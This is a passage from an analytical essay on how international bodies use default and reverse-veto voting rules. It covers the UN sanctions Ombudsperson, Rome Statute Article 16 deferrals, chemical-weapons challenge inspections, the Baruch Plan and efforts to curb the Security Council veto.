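The court cases are better evidence that the procedure works. Biersteker and van den Herik counted 50 concluded lawsuits against UN listings between 2000 and 2023. Of the 19 before the Ombudsperson started work in 2010, 18 concerned the counter-terrorism list. All 13 that have ended since 2017 concerned other lists. Some courts now refuse to hear a case until the person has gone to the Ombudsperson. Counter-terrorism cases may also have declined partly because many of the weakest listings from the early 2000s are gone.

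### An official without a secure job

The Ombudsperson decides whether the reverse veto applies, so the procedure is only as independent as the Ombudsperson. Richard Malanjum, a Malaysian judge appointed in 2022, complained in his 2024 report that the UN had not fixed the "underlying structural problems" behind the office's lack of autonomy. The Secretariat administers the office, and the Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract that depends on the budget. During the UN's cash shortage in 2024 and 2025, Malanjum had to postpone an interview with an applicant because there was no money for the trip. Slow translation delayed other cases.

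Malanjum, whom the Secretary-General had reappointed until February 2027, resigned in March 2025, with effect from October. An earlier departure left the post empty from August 2017 to July 2018, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018). During such a gap nobody can recommend a removal, so the sixty-day period never starts. The World Trade Organization's appeals tribunal had a similar weakness, and a single government could keep its seats empty. The Ombudsperson, by contrast, is appointed by the Secretary-General.

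The office's mandate also runs only until 17 June 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024). Renewing it takes an ordinary resolution, so one permanent member could end the procedure by vetoing the renewal, even though it can't block a removal in the committee by itself.

### One list out of many

The Ombudsperson can act only on the list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. In 2011, on the day it reversed the default, the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list. By 2025, 536 of the 879 people and organisations under UN sanctions (61%) were on lists that the Ombudsperson does not cover. Biersteker and van den Herik explain that the Council wanted to deal with the list causing most of the lawsuits, and to keep removals from complicating peace talks in other conflicts.

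People on the other lists still have to use the Focal Point. In July 2024 the Council let it gather evidence and write a full report, much as the Ombudsperson does, but not recommend a removal. The reverse veto applies only to a recommendation, so the committee decides these cases by ordinary consensus. When Biersteker and van den Herik finished their article, the Secretary-General had still not appointed anyone to run the new Focal Point, largely because the permanent members disagreed.

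The Council can also remove names itself. *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*, from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, notes that the Council took Syria's transitional president and interior minister off the Al-Qaida list by resolution in November 2025. China abstained. For a case this important, governments chose a public vote in which any permanent member could have vetoed the removal.

### Singapore's change to the Court's statute

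While the Security Council was reluctantly giving up some control over its terrorism sanctions list, it was also dealing with the International Criminal Court, whose founders had refused to give any permanent member a veto over prosecutions.

In 1994 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, produced a draft statute for an international criminal court. Under the draft, the court could not prosecute anyone over a situation that the Security Council was treating as a threat to peace unless the Council decided otherwise. If the Council had put an arms embargo on a country at war, for example, the prosecutor would have needed a Council resolution to charge one of the country's generals, and any permanent member allied with the general could have vetoed it. Without a resolution, the court could not have prosecuted anyone over the war, even if the Council had never voted on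 the question.

Singapore proposed the opposite rule in 1997, under which cases would go ahead unless the Council told the Court to stop. The United Kingdom backed the idea, though other permanent members wanted more control. The proposal became Article 16 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the Court. Under Article 16, the Council can adopt a resolution to suspend an investigation or prosecution for twelve months, and can renew the suspension in the same way.

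The general's allies now need nine Security Council votes and no veto to defer the trial. A permanent member that wants the trial to continue can veto the deferral or, if it lets one through, veto the renewal. Each deferral expires after a year, so the prosecution resumes if the Council deadlocks. The prosecutor can't easily abuse this advantage, because judges have to approve arrest warrants and confirm the charges before a trial.

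### The American deferrals

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court took effect on 1 July 2002. The United States had not joined, but the Court can try citizens of any country for crimes committed on a member's territory, and the Bush administration feared it would prosecute American peacekeepers. On 30 June the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia, and other missions were at risk. The Security Council gave way on 12 July and unanimously adopted Resolution 1422, which asked the Court to wait a year before pursuing personnel from non-member states over their conduct in UN operations.

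Canada and other governments objected that Article 16 was for suspending particular cases, not for exempting a whole class of people in advance. The United States got its way because it could veto something the other members badly wanted. A permanent member can still use its ordinary veto on one subject to bargain over another that is governed by a reverse veto.

Support for the exemption fell each year. In June 2003 the Council renewed it by twelve votes to none, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. In spring 2004 photographs appeared of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, urged the Council not to renew the exemption again. On 23 June the United States withdrew its draft because it could not find nine votes, and the exemption lapsed a week later without any member having to vote against it.

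### Kenya in 2013

Kenya and the African Union made the best-known attempt to defer an actual trial. The Court had charged Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto over the violence that killed more than a thousand people after Kenya's December 2007 election. Both denied the charges, and in March 2013 they won election as president and deputy president. That September gunmen attacked a shopping centre in Nairobi, and African governments argued that Kenya's leaders could not fight terrorism while on trial in The Hague.

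On 15 November 2013 seven members, including China and Russia, voted for a deferral, and none voted against. The other eight, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, abstained, which left the draft two votes short. By abstaining, they avoided openly opposing Africa's request but still let two prosecutions continue against the leaders of a friendly government.

The cases collapsed anyway. Later that month the Court's member states changed its rules so that senior officials could miss parts of their trials. The prosecutor dropped the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014, saying that Kenya had not cooperated and that witnesses had changed their stories. Judges ended Ruto's trial in 2016 for lack of evidence. The default allowed the cases to continue, but it gave the Court no way to make a government hand over documents.

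### What great powers did instead

The United States had already begun looking for other ways to protect Americans from the Court. A law passed in August 2002 allows the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans whom the Court detains. Around a hundred governments signed agreements not to surrender Americans to the Court. When the Council referred Darfur to the Court in 2005 and Libya in 2011, the United States had clauses added so that peacekeepers from countries outside the Court could be tried only in their own countries' courts. It could insist on those clauses because a referral takes an ordinary resolution, which the United States can veto.

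The United States has also sanctioned Court officials. In 2020 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and a colleague over an investigation in Afghanistan that covered American personnel. President Biden lifted them in 2021, but President Trump ordered new ones in February 2025, after the Court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors. One of the judges was Kimberly Prost, the former Ombudsperson, who had spent five years deciding whether people belonged on a sanctions list. She was sanctioned for a ruling that allowed the Afghanistan investigation.

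Russia responded similarly after the Court issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin in March 2023. It opened criminal cases against the prosecutor and several judges and put the prosecutor on its wanted list. Neither government had much hope of a deferral, since France and the United Kingdom belong to the Court and can each veto one.

### What the permanent members gave up

The permanent members gave up the power to keep a name on the Al-Qaida list by refusing to agree to its removal. They gave up little else, because adding a name still takes consensus, so each of them can protect its friends from being listed, and most UN lists work as before. The committee's ten elected members lost the same power, which may have made the change easier to accept.

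The permanent members lost a power that had existed only in a draft of the Court's statute, and some of them never agreed to lose it. The Rome conference adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, and no state had a veto. China and the United States opposed it, and neither they nor Russia have joined the Court. The permanent members kept their veto over Security Council referrals to the Court. In May 2014 Russia and China used it to block a referral of the war in Syria, although the other thirteen Council members voted in favour.

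The stakes were also very different. Article 16 can leave a great power unable to stop the prosecution of its own soldiers or president, whereas a removal from the Al-Qaida list usually concerns someone who matters little to a great power. A government that disagrees with a removal can also keep its national sanctions, as the United States did with Kadi until 2014, two years after the UN took him off its list.

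## Chemical weapons inspections that only a three-quarters vote can stop

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within twelve hours. Of the mechanisms in working treaties, this is the closest model for the urgent inspection an AI emergency might require, but no member appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection.

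### From request to access

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members elect the Executive Council, and its inspectors work for a Secretariat under a Director-General. Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, contains the voting rule, and an annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets most of the timetable.

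Suppose Norway suspects that a pesticide factory in Brazil is making nerve agent. The inspectors must come as fast as they can but have no fixed deadline, so their arrival time in the table, 36 hours after the request, is an assumption. The other times are the latest that the convention allows.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Norway sends its request to the Council and the Director-General, who checks that it is complete and starts preparing the team. |
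| 12 | The Council's time to stop the inspection runs out. |
| 24 | The Director-General tells Brazil which site the inspectors will visit. |
| 36 | The inspectors land in Brazil. |
| 48 | Brazil starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. |
| 60 | Brazil accepts the perimeter that Norway drew around the site, or proposes a wider one. |
| 72 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and take over the watch on the exits. |
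| 144 | Brazil lets the inspectors inside. |
| 228 | The inspection ends after 84 hours, unless Brazil agrees to extend it. |

Stopping the inspection takes 31 votes, which is three quarters of the Council's 41 members, rounded up. Norway and Brazil can't take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote but the number needed is still 31, so any nine of them can ensure the inspection goes ahead by supporting it, abstaining or staying away. No country has a veto. The Council may also stop a request only if it considers it "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention", so it can't do so just because members think Brazil is probably innocent.

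Norway can withhold the exact location until twelve hours before the inspectors land, when the Director-General has to pass it on. The Council may therefore have to decide before it knows where the inspectors are going. This makes it harder for a friendly government to warn Brazil which site to clear.

Brazil still has some time to hide evidence. It doesn't have to record traffic until twelve hours after the inspectors land, so trucks could leave unrecorded for a full day after Brazil learns the location. It has up to five days before it must open the site. Even once the inspectors are watching the exits, they cannot search people or private cars. But chemical traces are harder to remove than drums, and the inspectors can take air, soil and waste samples just outside the perimeter as soon as they reach it.

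### Managed access

Brazil has to let the inspectors in, but it can negotiate over what they see. Under "managed access", a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory analysis to checking whether particular banned chemicals are present. It may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to part of the site.

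In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons. It might, for instance, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors can't force a door open, but their report must assess how far the host cooperated, so a host that hides too much gives other governments a reason to suspect it.

Managed access makes compulsory inspection tolerable for states with military or commercial secrets. It also gives a state that is violating the convention a plausible excuse to restrict inspectors. The convention forbids a host from using these protections to conceal a violation, but inspectors who have not seen inside a room may be unable to tell whether the host is protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a violation.

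The convention also protects hosts from frivolous requests. Norway has to explain its suspicion and provide "all appropriate information" behind it. After the inspection, the Council reviews whether Norway abused its right, and if so considers whether Norway should pay some of the cost. The governments that could restore sanctions on Iran faced no such penalty for a bad complaint, even though a bad complaint could do far more damage there. A mistaken snapback would have put a country back under sanctions, while a mistaken inspection disrupts the host for a week. So it is reasonable to let one state start an inspection on weaker evidence than it would need to impose a punishment.

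### The opposite rule for nuclear tests

Four years after they finished negotiating the chemical convention, many of the same governments chose nearly the reverse rule for nuclear test inspections. Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour from a 51-member council, which has 96 hours to decide. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has used the rule.

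| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the council | 41 | 51 |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to approve the inspection |
| Default | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Effect of abstaining | Helps the inspection | Hurts the inspection |

If 25 members supported a nuclear inspection, 10 opposed it and 16 abstained, it would not happen. Under a three-quarters stop vote, it would easily go ahead.

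*A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), an account of the talks by the disarmament institute Acronym, describes how the negotiators arrived at 30. The United States wanted a "red light" system, under which inspections would go ahead unless a majority of the council voted to stop them. It argued that waiting for the council to approve each inspection would give evidence time to disappear. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia were more worried that rivals would use inspections to harass them or spy on their military sites. They wanted a "green light" system, under which each inspection would need approval from two thirds or three quarters of the council.

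Some governments proposed compromises. Iran wanted to adopt the chemical convention's rule that stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote, but only for requests based on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations. Under Australia's proposal, an inspection based on the stations' data would go ahead unless two thirds of the council objected, while one based only on a government's own intelligence would need two thirds in favour. This distinction was sensible because governments can check data from a shared network more easily than a rival's satellite pictures.

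The United States would not accept limits on using its own intelligence, partly because it feared the Senate would otherwise reject the treaty. China eventually gave way and concentrated on making inspections harder to approve. The chairman's draft required a simple majority of 26 votes to approve an inspection, which the Americans said they could "live with". China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said China could not sign on those terms. After direct talks between the two governments in August 1996, the United States accepted a threshold of 30 votes, just under three fifths.

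China and the other doubters did accept a reverse veto for inspections already under way. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval, and then carry on unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to stop them. If the inspectors themselves recommend ending the visit, it ends unless 34 members vote to continue. Starting an inspection and stopping one early therefore both require a broad coalition.

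The difference between the treaties probably also has a technical cause. A government can make nerve agent inside an ordinary-looking factory, where no distant sensor will detect it, so a visit may be the only way to find out. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive material, and the test ban provides for 321 monitoring stations to detect such signs. A council could look at the stations' data before voting. The United States had also been pressing for compulsory short-notice chemical inspections since 1984, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, so the idea was well established by the time the chemical talks ended.

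### Why nobody has requested one

In 1992 some people expected at least three or four challenge inspections a year. Mathews, an Australian scientist who followed the convention from its negotiation, reports that there had been none by its first review conference in 2003, and there is no public record of one since. The Secretariat kept a team ready to leave at short notice and held practice inspections, one of which covered the whole process from request to final report, so lack of preparation does not explain why there were no inspections in the early years.

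One reason is that governments had gentler options. A member can ask another to explain something suspicious, and the other must answer within ten days. The United States told the 2003 conference that it had used such consultations many times, "often with great success". China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, said that a challenge inspection should be a last resort. Britain said it would not wait for consultations if a concern was serious and urgent. Article IX supports Britain's position, but a government that goes straight to an inspection can still expect others to call it aggressive.

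### What happened in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. The OPCW sent special teams to check Syria's declaration of its weapons and to investigate later attacks, which gave other governments a way to get inspectors into the country without requesting a challenge inspection. But those teams needed Syria's cooperation. After the chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, inspectors waited in Damascus for a week before they could visit the site. Syria also once delayed a team by withholding visas, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Accuses Russia of ‘Obstructing’ Syrian Regime’s Accountability* reports that the OPCW refused to send the team until every member had a visa.

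The OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government opened the country to inspectors. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* describes a hidden stockpile that was then found. The United States (2025), which had never used the stronger power itself, told the Council that governments had tolerated Assad's "facade of engagement for a decade".

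The United States, the United Kingdom and France responded to the Douma attack by bombing three sites on 14 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. Legality aside, the coalition had good reasons to prefer bombing. It wanted to punish an attack, and an inspection can only establish facts. The inspectors might also have found nothing. They had visited one of the targets, the Barzah research centre, the previous November and reported no banned activity. A second clean report would have made the bombing much harder to defend.

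A challenge inspection was also poorly suited to finding Syria's hidden weapons, because the government requesting one has to name a particular site. It can't do that if it suspects a stockpile but doesn't know where it is.

### Accusations against Russia and Sudan

The poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 raised the same problem. Laboratories identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent, but this did not show where it was made. A small laboratory can produce enough to kill one person, and Russia could have had five days to clean the site. If inspectors had found nothing, Russia could have claimed that they had cleared it. Britain, the United States and their allies demanded an explanation through the OPCW but did not request a challenge inspection.

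Fear of retaliation may have contributed. After the Novichok attack in Salisbury in 2018, Russian officials suggested the poison might have come from Porton Down, the British defence laboratory nearby. If Britain had demanded entry to a Russian laboratory, Russia could have demanded entry to Porton Down, and Britain would have struggled to find the 31 votes to stop it. But governments seldom admit to such motives, so there is little direct evidence for this one.

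Russia has been just as cautious with its own accusations. It regularly accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and could have demanded an inspection of a Ukrainian site at any time. *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia, reported that Moscow was counting on a visit by OPCW experts in 2027.

Sudan is a better test of these explanations, because it has little power to retaliate against the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in the civil war but published no evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. Sudan denied the charge and complained that the United States had bypassed the OPCW. In July Sudan asked for the information behind the charge, as Sudan Tribune's *Sudan asks U.S. for evidence on chemical weapons claim* (2025) reports. By then the Trump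 administration had made its own finding against Sudan and imposed more sanctions.

Washington's silence about its evidence suggests it wanted to protect its sources. A challenge request would have increased the pressure to reveal them, although the phrase "all appropriate information" leaves an accuser some room to hold things back. This reason has weakened as other evidence has come out. A France 24 investigation pointed to chlorine attacks in September 2024. MyJoyOnline reports that Human Rights Watch called in October 2025 for an OPCW investigation, including by challenge inspection. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) that The Washington Post later described documents and videos that the newspaper said showed a secret chlorine stockpile and bomb tests.

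The United States has kept to sanctions and diplomacy. In March it asked Sudan to declare any production sites and munitions (United States, *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)*, 2026). In July the State Department said that a committee set up by Sudan was no substitute for an independent OPCW inspection (Sudan Tribune, 2026). The United States could have demanded that inspection itself, but it imposed further sanctions that month instead (Flatoff, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, 2026). Unlike an inspection, sanctions are under Washington's control and can't produce an embarrassing report. The war may also have discouraged a request, since inspectors would need safe passage to the site.

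By November 2026 some members had formally asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, and the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, had offered technical help. That month African states left Sudan out of their group on the Executive Council for the term starting in May 2027, according to *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* (Matiashe, 2026). This could make an inspection of Sudan slightly easier to stop, because the state that takes Sudan's seat can vote on the case, which Sudan itself could not have done.

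### Whether an unused power can deter

The lack of requests could also mean that the power deters violations. A government thinking of building a secret chemical weapons plant has to assume that any other member could send inspectors, and that its friends could not gather 31 votes in twelve hours. The threat may also help in private consultations, since a government that refuses to answer questions knows it could face an inspection. The successes the United States reported in 2003 are consistent with this, though they could equally have come from ordinary diplomacy.

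Deterrence may explain why no government has requested an inspection of a country that nobody seriously suspects, but it cannot explain why governments that publicly accused Syria, Russia and Sudan of violations did not request one either. Some officials and analysts worried early on that the power to request inspections would lose its credibility if nobody used it, and each of these cases has given future violators less reason to fear it.

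No request for a challenge inspection has ever reached the three-quarters vote, so the vote cannot be the main obstacle. The difficulty is that only governments can start an inspection, and an accusing government risks its relations with the accused, its intelligence sources, and its reputation if the inspectors find nothing. The Director-General cannot start one, even if the Secretariat strongly suspects a violation. An official with that power would have less to lose than a government, much as the UN Ombudsperson can recommend taking a name off the terrorism list without worrying about trade or alliances.

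Such an official would still depend on governments for money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Dallafior told members the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of 83 million euros, largely because the United States had not paid its share. The OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Under the convention, a government can check with the Director-General that the Secretariat is able to act immediately before it requests a challenge inspection. A long enough budget crisis could prevent an inspection even if the Council lacked the three-quarters vote needed to stop it.

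## Attempts to limit the great-power veto since 1946

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no veto because its members were designing a new organisation and could choose its voting rules. The Security Council's permanent members already have the veto, and each can block any attempt to take it away. Governments have been trying to limit it since 1946, when the United States itself proposed an exception for atomic weapons.

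### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve countries to propose international controls. Only the United States had atomic bombs. In March an American committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, proposed an international authority that would run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Inspectors would not have to work out why a country was running such a plant, because running one would be illegal. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the committee left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

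President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch insisted on adding penalties. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the treaty should fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, obstructing the authority's work or seizing one of its plants. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, but he wanted to leave the veto alone on every other subject.

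Baruch's main reason for removing the veto was speed. Once the authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might make a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," Baruch told the commission. Under the Charter, a permanent member that seized a plant could veto its own punishment. Under a reverse veto, it could have escaped only by winning a vote to stop the penalty. Baruch proposed only to remove the veto, and he did not say in his speech how many votes a penalty would need.

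Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received the speech warmly but called the veto clause "unrealistic" in private.

### The Soviet answer

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with disarmament. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass their own laws against violations within six. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* quotes him as saying that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances".

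The Soviet Union made some concessions on inspection that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's archive. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject any verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then suggested permanent inspection bodies linked to the Security Council, and Stalin approved. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could work under majority rule but still insisted on a veto over punishment.

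The commission adopted its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The other four permanent members had voted to give up part of their veto. But the commission could only make recommendations, and its report went to the Security Council.

Gromyko set out his objections in February 1947 at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He said that the Charter required the five powers to agree on sanctions, and that the proposal sowed "seeds of suspicion" by assuming from the start that a great power would cheat. He agreed that violators should be punished, and said the claim that the veto might prevent this was groundless. This was his weakest point, since a permanent member accused of cheating could veto sanctions against itself.

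A note to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948) records that on 22 June 1948 nine Council members voted to approve the majority's plan, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it. The Soviet vote vetoed the plan, which would have limited the veto.

### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that Baruch picked an unnecessary fight over the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto clause was pointless. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Council. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, agree that the veto was "strategically irrelevant". They add that Baruch had stressed it so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

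Wallace's argument holds for war. But a veto could still have blocked milder penalties that every UN member would have had to apply, and those penalties might have stopped a violation before anyone considered war.

Another explanation is the order of the plan's steps, which began with a survey of Soviet uranium and left American bombs until last. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process while losing little. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

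The simplest explanation is that neither government wanted an agreement on terms the other could accept. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". In Washington, officials increasingly believed that the United States could keep its monopoly (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need another ten or twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949.

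This last explanation is the most convincing. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb, and no voting rule could have solved that problem. Baruch would probably have failed even if he had dropped the veto clause. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it.

### The rule for changing the rule

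Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any one of the five can therefore block an amendment abolishing the veto, even if the other 192 UN members ratify it.

Under Article 109, two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can also call a conference to review the Charter, and no permanent member can veto the call. But any change the conference recommends needs the same ratifications as other amendments. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold such a conference at a suitable time, but it has never held one.

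The permanent members can give way under pressure. The UN's membership had nearly doubled as colonies became independent, and the new states wanted seats on the Council. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. Of the five permanent members, only China (then represented by the government in Taiwan) voted in favour, but all five had ratified the change by 1965. It reduced their share of the votes but left their vetoes unchanged.

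Governments have suggested many ways to reduce the veto without abolishing it. Peters's *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto* lists several, including a rule requiring two permanent members to block a resolution and a ban on vetoing action against genocide. None has been adopted, and some states outside the permanent five have also obstructed reform. IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026) reports India's complaint that 17 rounds of talks on Council reform had produced nothing. A small group led by Italy and including Pakistan had insisted on consensus, which prevented the talks from even adopting a text to negotiate over.

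Countries that hope for permanent seats are also ambivalent about the veto. In *Untied Nations?*, Chesterman (2025) notes that the African Union opposes the veto in principle but wants it for any new African permanent members. India says that new permanent members without a veto would be "second-class" (Daily Pioneer, *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be “second-class”*, 2026). A reform that satisfied them could leave the Council with more vetoes than it has now.

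### Taking the question to the General Assembly

Because amending the UN Charter is so difficult, most later attempts have tried to work around the veto. The oldest is the Uniting for Peace resolution, which the General Assembly adopted in November 1950. The Security Council had been able to support the defence of South Korea that summer only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. Once the Soviet delegate returned, the United States wanted another way to get UN backing.

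Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, if a veto keeps the Security Council from acting on a threat to peace, the General Assembly can take up the matter and recommend a response, including armed force. Any nine Council members (seven before the Council grew) or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session. The Council's vote to call a session is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

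Two crises in the autumn of 1956 show that the General Assembly's influence depends heavily on which states support it. After Britain and France vetoed resolutions on Suez, the Assembly held an emergency session, called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, largely because the United States put heavy financial pressure on Britain. Another session called on the Soviet Union to withdraw its troops from Hungary, but the Soviet Union ignored the call.

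Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Security Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly despite Russia's vote against it. On 2 March, 141 countries voted to demand that Russia withdraw, but the war continued. The Assembly can recommend sanctions or force, but it can't require any country to take part, whereas a reverse veto in the Council can produce a binding decision.

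### Promises of restraint

In October 2013 Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who later claimed credit for the Iran snapback, proposed that the permanent members agree among themselves not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The Secretary-General would decide whether a situation qualified if at least fifty countries requested it. The proposal exempted cases where a permanent member's vital national interests were at stake. France and Mexico turned the idea into a political statement in 2015. Peters counts 104 member states as signatories by about 2022, but France was the only permanent member among them.

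A group of smaller states produced a separate code of conduct in 2015. Its signatories promise not to vote against a "credible draft resolution" to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Peters counts 121 signatories, including France and the United Kingdom. The code has no formal test for whether a draft is credible, so each signatory decides for itself.

Most of these countries gave up very little by making the promises. Nearly all the signatories have no veto, and France and the United Kingdom had not used theirs since 1989. China, Russia and the United States signed neither text. Neither the statement nor the code mentions a permanent member that starts a war, though Peters argues that both should apply if it commits atrocities during the war.

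In September 2022 the United States made its own promise to use the veto only in "rare, extraordinary situations". Its ambassador pointed out that since 2009 Russia had cast 26 vetoes, China 12 and the United States only four. A year later Hamas attacked Israel and Israel began its campaign in Gaza, on which the United States had vetoed at least six resolutions by September 2025, according to Chesterman. Because the promise did not define an extraordinary situation, American officials could still argue that Gaza was one.

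Peters suggests that such promises may slowly gain some legal weight if governments keep them consistently. The American vetoes over Gaza make that less likely.

### A debate after every veto

After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, Liechtenstein led a campaign to make vetoes more embarrassing. On 26 April 2022 the General Assembly decided that it would hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless it was already meeting in emergency session on the same situation. The country that cast the veto can speak first. The Assembly also invites the Security Council to send a report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate. Eighty-three countries sponsored the resolution, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

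The first debate took place that June, after China and Russia had vetoed a resolution on North Korea's missile launches. Many delegates called it historic, and Liechtenstein hoped that having to answer to the Assembly would lead to fewer vetoes. The second, in July, followed a Russian veto on aid deliveries to Syria. By the third, in October, the debates no longer seemed new. Russia had vetoed a resolution condemning its referendums in occupied parts of Ukraine, and the Council's report was a single page listing the documents and the result. But the Assembly then adopted its own resolution on Ukraine's territorial integrity.

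From the rule's adoption to the end of 2025, permanent members vetoed at least fifteen draft resolutions, compared with roughly ten in the four years before. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza account for much of the increase, so the debates did not cause it, and fear of a debate may have prevented some vetoes. But if the debates strongly deterred vetoes, the effect should be visible by now.

The debate of 1 October 2026 concerned the Russian and Chinese veto on the Iran sanctions panel, which remained closed afterward. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, blamed the United States for leaving the nuclear agreement and for bombing Iran during negotiations. The European Union's delegate said no country should keep the Council from functioning. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, promised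 to send the Council a summary but said the debates could not replace action by the Council.

China and Russia had given much the same reasons when they cast the veto. Permanent members usually explain their votes in the Council, so the rule mainly makes them repeat the explanation to a larger audience. Peters thinks this has some value, because a government justifying itself in public must at least appeal to interests wider than its own. Brazil and India were sceptical from the start.

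By November 2026 another veto had ended the UN mission in Western Sahara after 35 years, as Gaston (2026) describes in *Beyond the Veto*. Gaston looks to precedents for ways the General Assembly could respond.

### The Emergency Platform

Secretary-General António Guterres tried to make part of the UN's response to a crisis automatic. In 2021, during the coronavirus pandemic, he proposed an "Emergency Platform" for shocks that affect many countries at once. In March 2023 he gave details in a policy paper that covered pandemics, climate disasters, major cyberattacks and unforeseen crises.

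He asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene the platform. In a large enough crisis, the Secretary-General would consult the presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council, among others, and then bring together governments, international lenders, companies and aid organisations. Governments would not have to vote first. The platform would operate for a limited period and could not impose anything on a country.

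Several governments still objected. They feared that the Secretary-General could declare an emergency without their consent, that the platform would duplicate existing bodies, and that it might be used to interfere in their affairs. Guterres had tried to address these fears by promising that the platform would not be a permanent institution and would respect national sovereignty.

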